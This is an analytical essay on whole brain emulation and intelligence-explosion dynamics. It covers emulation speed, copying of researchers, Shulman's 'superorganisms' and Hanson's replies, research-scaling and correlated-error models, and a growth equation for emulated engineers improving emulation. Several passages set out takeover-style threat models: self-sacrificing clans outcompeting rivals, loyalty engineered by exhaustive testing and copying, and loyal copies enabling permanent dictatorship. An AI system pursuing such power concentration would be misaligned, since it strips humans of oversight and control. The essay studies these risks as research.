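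Yudkowsky replies that the share of time spent waiting isn't fixed. Nobody has had much reason to build very fast instruments for slow human researchers, but people would invest in better ones once instruments became the bottleneck. He concedes that building equipment takes much longer than rewriting software, so waiting for new equipment could hold back even a very fast mind for a while.

Yudkowsky also suggests a way around the delay. He expected that a machine able to predict the shapes of proteins by thought alone might soon design molecular machines and use them to build faster tools. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved the prediction problem in 2020, but molecular machines of that kind have not followed. This doesn't refute Yudkowsky, who had in mind a machine much more intelligent than any person. But it suggests that for minds of human quality, solving one intellectual problem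 can still leave a lot of slow practical work.

Yudkowsky doubts that faster hardware will be a key continuing factor in an intelligence explosion. He expects better algorithms to matter more, and noted that the serial speed of chips had barely increased since 2004. His reasoning fits AI built from scratch better than emulation. If nobody understands an emulation well enough to give it better algorithms for thinking, its makers can improve on it mainly by running it faster and making more copies.

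Hanson is more sceptical, arguing that speed by itself should not increase economic growth much. If cost is proportional to speed, one emulation running at a thousand times human speed costs as much as a thousand running at human speed, and it does no more thinking in total. It does finish a long chain of thoughts sooner, which is worth a lot in some jobs and nothing in others.

Under Amdahl's law, waiting for experiments would limit how much fast emulations could speed up science, but it would do less to limit the risks they pose. Planning, programming and breaking into computers involve little waiting, and an emulation could do any of these during the subjective years before an experiment finished.

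### Thinking between hardware generations

Speed could also make the later transition to AI built from scratch safer. Salamon cites Yudkowsky's joke, the "Moore's Law of Mad Science", that the IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. As computers improve, people need less skill to build something dangerous with them. Emulations would speed up along with their computers, so from their point of view computers would stop improving. They would find it easier to keep track of the AI programs they were experimenting with.

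If a new generation of chips arrives every two calendar years, an emulation running at five times human speed would have ten years to think between generations, and one running at a thousand times would have 2,000. An AI training run that takes three calendar months would last 15 months for the first emulation and 250 years for the second. Both could use that time to study earlier results and look for faults before trying anything larger.

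The benefit depends on emulations speeding up with each generation of chips. If new chips mostly do more things at once and the delays between chips hardly change, an emulation's speed will stay about the same, while AI programs that divide their work more easily will continue to gain. Emulated researchers would then see computers improve only somewhat more slowly than people do now. They might also use the extra years to design better chips or more efficient AI, which would shorten the calendar time everyone else had to prepare.

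## Copying the ablest researchers

An owner who could not speed up an emulation could still run more copies of it. A group of copies might do things that no human institution can, even though each member is only as clever as the person it was copied from. Such a group would be a collective superintelligence in Bostrom's sense.

Much of the advantage comes from training. Each human specialist takes decades to educate. An emulation would need to be trained only once, and its owner could then copy it. If the training cost $10 million and the owner made 100,000 copies, the training would cost $100 per worker. Because owners can copy whichever trainee turns out best, Hanson expects them to want trainees who vary widely and workers who vary little.

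Owners could also save emulations and restore them later. Hanson estimates that an emulation could afford to store a backup of itself at least every five minutes of subjective time. A laboratory could restart a team from a backup made on its best day, set ten copies to work on a different problem each, and shut them down afterwards. Most emulations in Hanson's scenario are "spurs", temporary copies that end after one short task. Using them cuts costs by a factor of two or three, but the original learns nothing from the work.

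According to Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, a review of *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects nearly all emulations to descend from a few hundred to a thousand people, most of them among the world's most productive. He compares the typical emulation to billionaires, heads of state and Olympic gold medallists. Emulations no smarter than the people they copy could therefore still be as smart as the ablest humans.

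A 1999 chess match hints at what a group could gain by copying its members' skill. Garry Kasparov, then world champion, played over the internet against a team of more than 50,000 people, who chose their moves by majority vote. Kasparov won after four months and said he had never worked so hard. Yudkowsky points out that the team played far better than its strongest members could alone, but had no way to copy one player's skill to the others. A team of emulations could have included thousands of masters. Yudkowsky later learned that Kasparov had been reading the team's online discussion, which makes the match weaker evidence of how badly human groups scale.

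### Shulman's superorganisms

*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) argued that competition would favour "superorganisms", groups of related emulations whose members are willing to sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. Such groups may be the most productive way to use copies, but most people would probably refuse to take part in one.

The sacrifice would usually be deletion. An employer could save an emulation when it was most rested and focused, start a fresh copy from that state for each short task, and delete the copy when the task was done. No copy would get tired or bored, and Shulman thought this might raise output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour. Emulations that cared about their own survival would rather escape, but members of a superorganism would accept deletion.

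Shulman expected larger gains from experimenting with training. A superorganism could teach a skill to thousands or millions of copies in different ways, keep the best performers, delete the rest and repeat. It could secure loyalty in a similar way, by testing one saved emulation exhaustively in staged situations and then filling a whole organisation with copies of it. If the group replaced each copy after a short time, the copies' values would not have time to drift apart.

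Some people might already be willing to live like this. Shulman cites a survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Others might accept deletion as a soldier accepts the risk of death. Even someone who cared only about their own future copies would have reason to make those copies care about one another.

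Such groups could outcompete others. In an unregulated market, emulations would multiply until they earned barely enough to rent their hardware, so a lineage that was even modestly more productive could outbid the rest for computers. A superorganism could also recover the cost of expensive training more easily, because its members would not undercut it by selling cheap copies of themselves. A country that banned these practices might fall behind one that allowed them.

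Superorganisms might also be harder to deter from war. Shulman imagines two powers, either of which could destroy the other by striking first but would lose 90 per cent of its own inhabitants to retaliation. That would be a disaster for ordinary people, but a superorganism could replace the lost members once it had built new hardware, so its members would regard the loss as no worse than everyday deletion.

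Shulman also saw a possible benefit in that rival superorganisms could enforce treaties through joint teams of inspectors, regularly restoring the inspectors to saved states so that they could not take secrets home. Enough such treaties might produce a single global authority and end the most dangerous competition. But a government that could assign a loyal copy to watch every resident could also maintain a permanent dictatorship. When Sandberg defended emulation as the gentler route, he treated clans of copies that act as one agent as an exception, but if Shulman is right, competition would make them the norm.

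### Hanson's reply

Hanson answered in a blog post, *Shulman On Superorgs*. He agreed that creatures with shared values coordinate better, but perhaps not by much, and he thought that keeping values aligned could take a lot of resources. Successful species and organisations achieve strong loyalty within a single body, team or firm, but much less across a whole species or nation. The values of a large system's parts also tend to diverge as the parts adapt to different circumstances.

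Restarting everyone from one saved mind would prevent the divergence, but the group would lose what its members had learned. If one copy spends a year on battery chemistry and another on contract law, it may be hard to merge them into one mind that knows both. The group would then keep restarting a generalist who was worse at each job than a specialist. Hanson also doubted that engineers could make minds much more loyal without losing something else, such as mental agility, because evolution has already adapted people to work in loyal teams.

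Hanson thought property rights, contracts and trade could achieve most of the gains Shulman described. Before being copied, an emulation could agree that the copy's life would end when the copy could no longer pay for its hardware. Keeping that agreement takes much less commitment than devotion to a superorganism. Hanson concluded that Shulman had shown at most that organisations of emulations would be somewhat larger than today's.

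Hanson raises strong objections to the idea that shared values alone would let one group take over the world, but his own forecast narrows the disagreement. He expects clans, meaning all the copies of one person, to act as units in finance, law and politics, and Reason puts their possible size at billions or even trillions of members. A clan that size would be far more powerful than any existing company, even if none of its members would die for it. Many clans would still compete in Hanson's forecast, and Sandberg's case for a gentler transition depends on that competition.

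### How much research a million copies would do

Researchers who work at the same time duplicate some of one another's efforts and have to wait for one another's results. Economists allow for this by assuming that the rate of progress rises with the number of researchers, N, raised to a power λ (lambda) that is usually below one:

rate of progress ∝ N^λ

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord 2026) calls the loss the "stepping-on-toes effect". The table shows how much faster a group of copies would make progress than a single researcher.

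| λ | 1,000 copies | 1 million copies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4 times | 16 times |
| 0.5 | 32 times | 1,000 times |
| 0.75 | 178 times | about 32,000 times |
| 1 | 1,000 times | 1 million times |

These figures overstate how much the copies would add, because important fields already have many researchers. In a field with 10,000 equally able people, adding a million copies would increase the workforce about a hundredfold. At λ = 0.5, progress would be ten times faster.

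The rule fits Sandberg's judgement, in *Why early singularities are softer*, that 10,000 people working for a year probably could not match 1,000 people working for ten. Both groups put in 10,000 person-years. At λ = 0.5, the larger group produces √10,000 × 1 = 100 units of progress in its one year, and the smaller group produces √1,000 × 10 ≈ 316 in its ten.

Nobody knows the right value of λ. *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge* (Sequeira and Neves, 2020) combined many published estimates and found an average of about 0.2, with higher values in studies that measured research by labour. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) lists earlier estimates from 0.10 to 0.85. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) explains that λ is hard to estimate partly because it is unclear what to measure. Some economists count researchers as the input and others count spending, while the output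 may be patents or productivity. All these estimates come from human workforces, so applying them to a sudden thousandfold increase is a large extrapolation.

Research also gets harder as a field advances. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) found that American research effort had grown 23-fold since the 1930s while productivity growth had slowed, so research productivity had fallen by a factor of 41. By then, doubling the number of transistors on a chip took 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s.

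A fixed number of copies would therefore speed up progress most at the beginning. Suppose that the chip industry had employed its 2014 research workforce from 1971 onwards, that extra researchers never got in one another's way, and that the difficulty of each doubling depended only on how advanced chips already were. On Bloom and colleagues' figures, the industry would have made 43 years of progress in about 14 years. It would have progressed 18 times as fast as the real industry at the start and at the same pace as the real industry by the end.

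Copying would avoid some causes of diminishing returns. A human field that expands quickly may have to hire less able people, whereas the millionth copy would be as able as the first. But Bloom and colleagues also suggest that λ may be lower when research expands suddenly than when it grows over many years, which would reduce the benefit of starting all the copies on the same day.

Yudkowsky thinks extra scientists help science very little, and he considers several possible reasons. One is that discoveries build on one another, which would limit copies as much as people. Another is that the skill of doing good science survives only in a few lineages of teachers and students, because nobody knows how to write it down. Copying would solve that problem. A third is that new ideas have to wait for older scientists to retire. Copying could make this worse, since a saved mind keeps its opinions.

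*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that the growth of AI research labour could bring a century of technological progress in less than a decade, which requires progress to be at least ten times faster. If the speedup came only from adding researchers, the workforce would have to grow about 22-fold if λ is 0.75, 100-fold if it is 0.5, and 100,000-fold if it is 0.2. It would have to grow even more as ideas become harder to find.

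### Minds that make the same mistakes

A million copies of one chemist would have the same training, habits and blind spots. If the chemist wrongly dismissed a promising approach, all the copies probably would too.

When a group averages its members' estimates, the errors that differ tend to cancel out but the errors they share remain. If the errors of any two members have a correlation of ρ (rho), then N members are worth only

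N_eff = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. However large the group becomes, N_eff never exceeds 1/ρ. With a correlation of 0.7, even a million copies would be worth only about 1.4 independent minds.

Repeated guesses by the same person give a rough idea of how copies might behave. In *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments*, van Dolder and van den Assem (2018) studied about 1.2 million guesses at the number of objects in a container at Dutch casinos. They found that averaging a person's guesses improved accuracy, but calculated that averaging even an unlimited number of guesses from one person would be only about as good as averaging two people's guesses.

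Copying the ablest people might make this problem worse. Fiechter and Kornell (2021), in *How the wisdom of crowds, and of the crowd within*, asked people to estimate how many asterisks they had just seen. After 12 practice rounds with feedback, they were much more accurate, but they answered so consistently that averaging each person's answers no longer helped.

Language models are a closer comparison, because their users already run identical copies. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found that groups of 5 to 40 copies of a small model, forecasting together, were no more accurate than a single copy. Each group was worth about 1.4 independent forecasters, as the formula predicts for the measured correlation of 0.696. Mixing two different models raised this to about 2.3. Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based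 Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* that two diverse agents could match or beat 16 identical ones. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) cites research showing that more capable models also tend to make more similar errors.

Shared errors matter less when copies can divide up a search. In *AgentFugue* (2026), up to eight copies of one model shared a memory while they searched for answers to difficult questions. Each copy's performance stopped improving once the group had grown to about five copies, but the copies kept following different paths and the group's performance kept improving. A million copies of the chemist could likewise test a million different compounds. They would be much less useful for judging whether the theory behind the tests was right, or for checking one another's safety work.

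Owners could reduce the problem by training copies separately. In the casino study, the correlation between a person's first two guesses fell from more than 0.8 when they were made together to about 0.5 when they were made several weeks apart. Copies that had spent ten years in different laboratories would presumably differ much more. *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI* (2026) similarly calls diversity among AI agents "an engineered condition" that having many agents does not produce by itself. In one of Yang and colleagues' tests, giving agents different personas raised the accuracy of eight-agent debates on maths problems from 75 to 86 per cent, but slightly lowered that of two-agent debates.

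Teams could also combine copies of different people, as Hanson expects, but errors that most people share would remain. In the 2015 casino competition, the average of more than 400,000 guesses was 86 per cent too high, even with the averaging method that best suited the data.

Training copies separately also gives up some of the benefits of copying. An owner who wants a hundred different experts has to pay for a hundred educations, and after years apart the experts may no longer share values. A superorganism would have to trade off how fully it could trust its members against how well they could catch one another's mistakes.

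### Whether this would be a slow takeoff

A million copies of the most able researchers could outperform every existing research organisation. But takeoff, as Bostrom defines it, ends only when machine intelligence vastly exceeds that of all humanity combined, so its speed depends on how long the copies would take to reach that point.

Suppose the remaining research consists entirely of thought and would take a human institute of 1,000 equally able people 50 years. The table shows how long it would take copies running at five times human speed, the estimated limit for a detailed emulation on today's chips.

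| λ | 5,000 copies | 1 million copies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 7 years | 2.5 years |
| 0.5 | 4.5 years | 4 months |
| 0.75 | 3 years | 3 weeks |
| 1 | 2 years | 4 days |

On the central estimate of what one emulation needs, the world's AI chips could run roughly five thousand emulations at the end of 2027. With that many copies, the transition would take years at any of these values of λ, a speed Bostrom would call moderate. With a million copies, it could take anywhere from a few days to a few years. None of these results is a slow takeoff by his definition, even though no mind doing the research is smarter than a human.

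Experiments could still make the takeoff slow. If half of the institute's 50 years went to experiments that nobody could speed up or run in parallel, the transition would take at least 25 years, however many copies worked on it. With copied researchers, the takeoff would therefore be slow only if the work requires a lot of waiting or hardware is so scarce that few copies can run.

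## Improving an emulated mind that nobody understands

Running emulations faster or copying them doesn't make each mind any cleverer. That would require changing the emulated brain, which its builders might not know how to do if they copied it without a theory of how it thinks. The developers of an AI built from scratch are better placed, because they chose its architecture, training data and training goal, and can change any of these and try again. If this difference matters enough, emulations could stay about as clever as humans for a long time.

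People would not learn how their neurons work by becoming software. An emulated accountant who opened the file containing their own brain would find trillions of numbers and understand them no better than anyone else. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* assumes otherwise when it predicts that a faithful emulation would be able to raise its own intelligence by modifying itself.

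In their 2008 debate, Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about most things, but both expected emulated minds to be hard to improve. Yudkowsky thought it would be difficult to modify a brain "without superhuman intelligence". If so, emulations with human-level intelligence would struggle to make themselves smarter, and adding more researchers of the same ability wouldn't help much. Hanson, drawing on his own experience with AI, expected engineers to make the easy gains first and then find the rest very hard, though he added that a society enriched by emulations might still achieve them. If he was right, extra researchers would help, but each improvement would take more work than the last.

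### Why a brain is hard to edit

Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a compiler turns it into object code, the instructions that a machine runs. In *Critical take on The Age of Em*, a message to a futurist mailing list, Hanson (2016) compared the brain to tangled object code without its source. He imagined someone who is given dozens of old financial programs in this form and has to extract one general program for the same tasks.

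Hanson's essay *How Does Brain Code Differ?* suggests how brains became so tangled. A programmer who needs a new function can usually write it as a separate piece of code. Evolution couldn't do this, because brain tissue takes up space and uses a lot of energy. New abilities had to come from growing more tissue, losing old functions or reorganising what was already there. Over millions of years this produced a system whose parts depend heavily on one another. Brains also don't separate memory from processing, or learning from doing, so an engineer who wanted to double an emulation's memory would have no separate memory to enlarge.

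The same essay notes that brains survive local damage much better than programs. One wrong character can stop a program from running, while a person who has had a small stroke may lose one ability and keep the rest. An emulation might therefore tolerate many clumsy experiments even if it is hard to redesign.

Hanson was replying on the mailing list to Rafal Smigrodzki, who thought brains would be much easier to edit than old software. Smigrodzki argued that a brain organises itself by applying a fairly small number of principles to generic hardware and a lifetime of experience, so an engineer would need to understand only the principles. The small size of the human genome gives this some support. The inherited design it holds takes up about 0.8 gigabytes, while the synapses of a detailed emulation take up about 3.5 million gigabytes, roughly four million times as much.

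But a short program can still be hard to read, and the genome has no comments to explain it either. Hanson replied that nobody knows whether the brain runs on a few principles or also needs a lot of other detail. Smigrodzki also pointed to devices that move a limb using signals from a few hundred electrodes, bypassing whole regions of the nervous system. These devices are good evidence that engineers can replace a part of the brain when they know what it is supposed to do, but they don't know that about the parts that produce good ideas.

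This ignorance would probably shrink once emulations existed. Neuroscientists can't record every neuron in a living brain, but in an emulation they could record all of them, repeat the same moment a thousand times and change one synapse each time. Shulman argued in the 2008 debate that researchers could experiment on working emulations to find out precisely how human minds work. The lack of a theory is therefore a better reason to expect a slow start than a permanent limit.

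### Chalmers on methods that stop at human level

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) asks whether the method that first produces human-level AI would also produce AI above that level. He calls a method "extendible" if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Having children produces human-level intelligence, but it isn't obviously extendible, since getting better at conceiving children doesn't make the children more intelligent.

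Chalmers thinks better scans and neuron models can make an emulation match the original brain but can't take it any further. He expects people to be able to extend machine learning, artificial evolution and direct programming soon after these methods reach human level, whereas emulation would need help from another method.

Chalmers nevertheless expects AI beyond human level to follow emulation within decades, which he considers a cautious estimate. Emulated researchers on fast hardware or in large groups could look for an extendible method. Engineers might also modify emulations significantly, or learn enough from them about human thought to build something else. His timeline is compatible with a takeoff that Bostrom would call slow.

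He also considers whether humans are at a local maximum of intelligence, with "no easy path from systems like us to more intelligent systems". He doesn't find this very plausible for AI in general. It is a more serious possibility for emulations, because anyone who modifies one has to start from a human brain, while someone who builds AI from scratch can start elsewhere.

### Trial and error on copies

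Engineers could look for improvements without understanding how an emulated mind works. In his paper on superorganisms, Shulman suggested changing an emulation's software to mimic the effects of drugs, brain surgery or different genes. He expected most of these changes to leave the emulation impaired or mentally ill, but a few to make it more productive. The owner could keep the best of the altered copies and delete the rest, as with copies that had been trained differently.

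*Should We Shred Whole-Brain Emulation?*, a forum thread started by someone who expected emulations to be very easy to change, lists some of the ways engineers could change them. They could make any chosen neurons fire in any pattern. They could set how much of each chemical signal a neuron releases and how many receptors its neighbours have for it, which would also let them change what the emulation finds pleasant. They could remove or add tissue. Adding neurons would only require adding connections to a file, whereas a surgeon grafting them into a living brain would have to restore the blood supply and weave long fibres through the existing ones.

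Engineers could also alter how the emulation learns by multiplying every change that the update rules make to its synapses by a constant. With a constant of 1.5, each experience would change the synapses 50% more. The emulation might learn faster, but it might also overwrite its old memories faster or become fixated on whatever happened last. Changing the constant would be easy, but without a theory, engineers could find the best value only by experiment.

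How much they would gain depends on how many experiments they could run at once and how many rounds they could complete. Suppose each experiment makes a random set of small changes. The average set lowers the emulation's score on a test of research ability by two points, and the results follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point. If the owner tries N sets and keeps the best, the expected gain is

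gain = z_N − 2

where z_N is the expected highest value among N draws from a standard bell curve.

| Copies tested in one round | z_N | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | none (the best copy is half a point worse) |
| 100 | 2.5 | 0.5 points |
| 5,000 | 3.7 | 1.7 points |
| 1 million | 4.9 | 2.9 points |

Testing a million copies instead of 5,000 less than doubles the gain from picking the best one. Another round that starts from the winner could double the gain with no extra hardware, so once there are a few thousand copies, the number of rounds matters more than the number of copies. The number of rounds depends on how long each test takes in subjective time.

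| Length of each test | Rounds per calendar year at 5 times human speed | At 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|
| One subjective day | about 1,800 | 365,000 |
| One subjective month | about 60 | about 12,000 |
| One subjective year | 5 | 1,000 |

With 5,000 copies, month-long tests and an emulation running at five times human speed, the gains would add up to about 100 points in a year. This is an upper limit, because it assumes that good changes never become rarer or interfere with one another. If Hanson is right that easy gains come first, progress would slow long before then. Large improvements from random changes might also be far rarer than the bell curve implies, because the parts of a brain depend so heavily on one another.

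Short tests allow more rounds but miss slow damage. Yudkowsky warned that emulated people who seemed nice at first might all slowly go insane in the same way. If a change causes a breakdown after eight months, a one-month test will pass it, and the owner may build ten more generations on top of it. The owner can remove the fault by reverting to a saved state, but only after somebody has noticed it. Tests lasting a year of the emulation's time would catch the fault, but at five times human speed they would allow only five rounds per calendar year.

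A test also selects for whatever raises the score. A copy might score higher because it reasons better, or because it has become obsessive and stopped caring about anything but the test. Shulman thought competition would make this problem worse. If a change raised output but risked madness or altered values, the groups that accepted it could outbid the others for hardware, and the others might have to adopt it to survive. The groups least concerned about keeping emulations human would then be best placed to improve them quickly.

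Shulman also pointed out that some improvements might work only on the brain in which engineers found them. These improvements would accumulate among copies of that brain, and rivals could not simply adopt them. This is a problem for Sandberg's view that no emulation would get far ahead of the others, since that view requires improvements to be slow or easy to share.

Moral objections might slow the search more than ignorance would. When Hanson predicted similar experiments to make emulations cheaper, Yudkowsky called this "completely unethical", since it could amount to torturing and killing large numbers of people. Hanson didn't think it obviously unethical to experiment on a willing volunteer. But the volunteer would consent before being copied, and an impaired copy might be unable to withdraw that consent. If a country required every copy to be able to stop the experiment, its researchers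 would have far fewer failures to learn from.

Some improvements would leave the emulated brain unchanged. The forum thread suggests giving emulations very fast links to ordinary software and to one another, so that an emulation could run a calculation or query a database much as a person recalls a fact. Engineers would need to know how to deliver the results in a form the brain could learn to use, but not how the brain thinks. The thread argues that a sufficiently good link would turn the emulation and its software into a single system with abilities that no person has.

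### Cheaper minds and better minds

Hanson expected engineers to make emulations far cheaper without making them much cleverer, and Yudkowsky objected that anyone who could do the first could also do the second. The objection would fail if engineers could cut the cost without understanding the emulated mind, but Yudkowsky doubted that they could. He gave the example of a bird, arguing that the claim that engineers could emulate a whole bird is much weaker than the claim that they could make the emulation several orders of magnitude more efficient without knowing how the bird works.

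Estimates of the computation needed for a synapse-level emulation partly support Hanson's answer that the first emulation would contain a lot of needless detail. Updating each synapse only when a signal arrives would cut the computation by a factor of 10 to 50, and a programmer could do this without knowing what the signals mean.

Further savings would be harder to explain this way. After that reduction, an emulation would still need several hundred times more computation than Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain's useful work. Engineers could close some of the gap by deleting synapses and checking the result. They would probably close most of it only by replacing whole circuits with shorter programs that do the same job, which requires knowing what the circuits do. Hanson may therefore be right about the first factor of fifty or so, and Yudkowsky about the rest.

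Ways to make an emulation cheaper are also easier to find than ways to make it better. An engineer who removes a detail only has to check that nothing important changed, and an over-detailed model would contain a great many details that could be removed safely. Changes that improve a mind are likely to be much rarer, so costs could fall for some time before quality began to rise.

Yet the search for savings would teach engineers something about thought. Suppose they remove one kind of connection and the emulation loses track of long sentences, then remove another and it stops noticing its own mistakes. After a few thousand such failures, they would know roughly which parts support which abilities, and where to experiment to strengthen one. Yudkowsky's inference is more convincing as a claim that engineers' knowledge of how to find savings and of how to upgrade the emulation would grow together.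 It is too strong if it means that any large saving implies the ability to upgrade.

### Training a network to imitate an emulation

Distillation might make emulations cheaper to run with hardly any understanding of how they work. Developers of language models already use this method, training a small "student" network to reproduce the output of a larger "teacher" network. With an emulation as the teacher, the student would not have to model individual neurons, so it might run on a tiny fraction of the hardware.

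The training could use either the emulation's behaviour or its internal activity. Speech conveys only a few dozen bits of information per second. If each of the brain's 86 billion neurons fires once a second, a record of the firing would contain 86 billion events per second. A student trained on this record would have much more to learn from, especially if engineers could divide the brain into regions and imitate them one at a time. But a brain as interdependent as Hanson describes might not divide so neatly.

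Nobody knows how faithful the student would be over long periods. It might reproduce the next few seconds of someone's conversation quite well, because even a short recording contains many examples of a few seconds. To learn how a person's beliefs and friendships change over a year, it would need examples of whole years. At $8,000 per hour of thought, the estimated price for an emulation running at five times human speed, one subjective year costs about $70 million. A hundred different years would be a small training set, but it would cost $7 billion and consist of the lives of a hundred people.

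Small errors would compound. Suppose one student loses 0.1 per cent of its remaining resemblance to the original each day and another loses 1 per cent. Nobody could tell them apart after a day, but after a year the first would keep about 69 per cent of the resemblance and the second less than 3 per cent.

*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* describes a related danger in emulations whose makers use machine learning to fill gaps in their knowledge of the brain. Such a system might behave just like a human for about 30 seconds and then gradually become something alien, because it learns as well as a human does but in a different way. Finding a mechanism that works is much easier than finding the one people have.

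An unfaithful student could still be a very capable worker, and it wouldn't have the limitation Chalmers saw in emulation. It would be an ordinary trained network, so its owners could enlarge it, give it more data or reward it for better results. Distillation could turn a mind that people don't know how to extend into one they do. But the owners would lose much of the assurance that came from copying a person, and the result would be closer to AI built from scratch than to an emulation.

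### Whether emulations have an equivalent of scaling

Today's language models are strong evidence that people can quickly improve something they don't understand. Their developers can inspect every number in a network but can't explain most of what it does. The models have still improved very fast, largely because developers made the networks bigger and trained them for longer on more data. Developers could do this without understanding the networks because they understood the training process.

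Training also gives much better guidance than random trial and error. After each batch of examples, the software calculates for every connection whether a slightly higher or lower value would have reduced the error, then adjusts them all. An engineer who tries random changes on copies of an emulated brain learns only which copy scored best.

The makers of an emulation would have a finished mind but not the evolution and childhood that produced it, much like people who download a trained language model without its training data. Those people can still do a lot with the model, such as trim it, connect it to tools and train it further on problems with checkable answers. Further training of this kind has produced some of the largest recent gains in language models. The nearest equivalent for an emulation is education, and the people chosen for copying would probably already be well educated.

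Engineers might use machine learning methods to adjust an emulation's synapses directly. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* notes that researchers have already trained models of parts of the fly's brain to perform a task. Doing the same to a human emulation would be machine learning with a person as the starting point. The essay warns that developers can easily find a training signal for usefulness, but not for being human-like or good. Each round of training could make the emulation more useful but less like a human.

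The closest equivalent to a bigger network is a bigger brain. Human evolution is somewhat encouraging, since a human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's and built on broadly the same plan. Adding neurons to an adult emulation would be easy, but nobody knows whether an adult mind could learn to use many billions of them. Engineers might have to start with an emulated infant and let the larger brain develop as the child grew up. They would then need the rules by which a brain grows, as well as the update rules for learning.

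A childhood and education of 20 subjective years would take four calendar years at five times human speed. Engineers could raise many children with different brains at once, but they would have to wait four years for the results of one generation of designs before starting the next.

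## When emulated engineers improve emulation: the feedback loop

Engineers who can't make an emulated mind smarter may still be able to make it run on less computing power. If those engineers are emulations themselves, each efficiency gain lets the same computers run more of them, and the extra engineers can look for further gains. This loop could quickly produce an enormous workforce, or it could stall because each gain is harder to find than the last.

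Hanson and Shulman argued about this loop in November 2008. *Emulations Go Foom* (Hanson, 2008) describes a fairly ordinary new industry, although "foom" is slang for explosive self-improvement. Once the first emulation worked, its makers would try many ways to cut its running cost. They would start selling copies when a copy cost much less than the wages of some profession. It might then take months or years for regulators to approve the new workers and for employers to reorganise around them. Competitors would be close behind.

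Shulman (2008), in *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff*, replied that the makers would do better to staff the project with copies of an emulated engineer as soon as a copy cost less to run than a human engineer cost to hire. One emulation could study the project's design at high speed, and the project could then make as many copies of it as its computers could run. Progress would depend on the supply of computers rather than experts.

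Shulman expected this to happen while improvement was still fairly easy. A few thousand people of mixed ability would have brought the cost down to that level, so they would still have been making good progress. If millions of copies of the best of them took over the work, he thought they would quickly find large savings, even with diminishing returns.

### The growth equation

Shulman's model has three quantities:

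- s is the stock of knowledge, measured as the total researcher-years spent on emulation design so far.
- h is the amount of hardware the project has.
- e is the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run.

The workforce is h × e, and each researcher adds one researcher-year of knowledge per year, so

ds/dt = h × e(s)

Efficiency is written e(s) because it depends on how much the researchers have learned. Shulman held h fixed in the short run and did not choose a formula for e(s), and one reader of the post asked whether somebody could explain it with equations. A simple choice is

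e = a × s^b

where a is a constant and b measures how strongly knowledge raises efficiency. Each doubling of s doubles efficiency b times. If the project starts with knowledge s₀ and a workforce of W₀, there are three kinds of growth:

- If b is below 1, the workforce keeps growing, but its percentage growth slows down.
- If b is exactly 1, the workforce doubles at regular intervals of ln 2 × s₀ ÷ W₀.
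- If b is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and the workforce becomes infinite after a time of s₀ ÷ ((b − 1) × W₀).

No real workforce becomes infinite. As Ord says of such models, something the equation leaves out must become dominant before the predicted date.

Suppose 1,000 people have worked on emulation for ten years, so s₀ is 10,000 researcher-years. The table compares a project that continues with 1,000 researchers to one with enough hardware for a million. The middle column assumes a project that uses all the AI chips the world might have at the end of 2027, which could run roughly 5,000 emulations at five times human speed, equivalent to 25,000 researchers.

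| | 1,000 researchers | 25,000 researchers | 1 million researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| b = 0.5: growth of the workforce in the first year | 5% | 125% | about 50-fold |
| b = 1: doubling time | 6.9 years | 3.3 months | 2.5 days |
| b = 1.5: time until the explosion | 20 years | 10 months | 7 days |

A thousand times as much hardware makes everything happen a thousand times sooner, but it doesn't change the kind of growth. Shulman wrote that ten times the hardware needed for steady doubling would bring "an immediate explosion". With this formula, it would only make the doubling ten times faster. People outside the project might not care about the difference, because a workforce that doubles every 2.5 days grows a thousandfold in 25 days. Even with b at 0.5, a million researchers would become about 50 million in a year, although growth would be slowing. The amount of hardware can therefore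 matter as much as b to a government that has to react.

The equation leaves out the diminishing returns from many people working in parallel. If a thousand times as many researchers make progress only about 32 times as fast (λ = 0.5), the 6.9-year doubling time falls to about 80 days instead of 2.5. The equation also leaves out any time spent waiting for experiments.

### How hard the next improvement would be

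b would probably change as the work went on. Bostrom expects recalcitrance to drop once the work shifts from scanning to software. Part of that drop would come from simpler models of neurons that preserve what the neurons do. If computing power had been plentiful during development, developers would have had little reason to write efficient code, so there might be many easy improvements left to make.

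Bostrom also expects gains beyond better code. The project could scan more people with different skills. No one has ever managed workers who can be copied, reset and run at different speeds, so the project's managers could also learn how to organise them better.

Later, recalcitrance would rise because the worst inefficiencies would be gone, managers would have tried the obvious ways of organising the work, and one more brain scan would add little. Bostrom thinks a single scan might be enough, because its copies could train in different fields. Politics could also make improvement harder if emulations or their human supporters won limits on copying and experiments. But competition could push governments to allow more exploitation of emulations than they had at first.

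Hanson also expected the easy savings to come first. In both accounts, b would start high and then fall, so an early burst of growth would be poor evidence that growth would continue.

Shulman doubted that hard problems would hold back such a workforce for long. In the discussion under Hanson's post, he imagined an engineer who studies for a hundred subjective years in eight hours and then splits into a million copies running at a thousand times human speed. He asked whether they could really fail to build a superhuman AI from scratch within a month. His example requires speeds far above the fivefold limit estimated for a detailed emulation on today's chips. Still, engineers who ran out of ways to improve emulation could work on something else, such as building AI from scratch.

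Some of the easy ways to reduce computation may already be in use before the loop begins. The estimate of 20,000 chips per emulation already includes the largest known reduction, which comes from updating each synapse only when a signal arrives. Each emulation runs at five times human speed, so the work of one researcher takes 4,000 chips, compared with about 15 on Carlsmith's central estimate.

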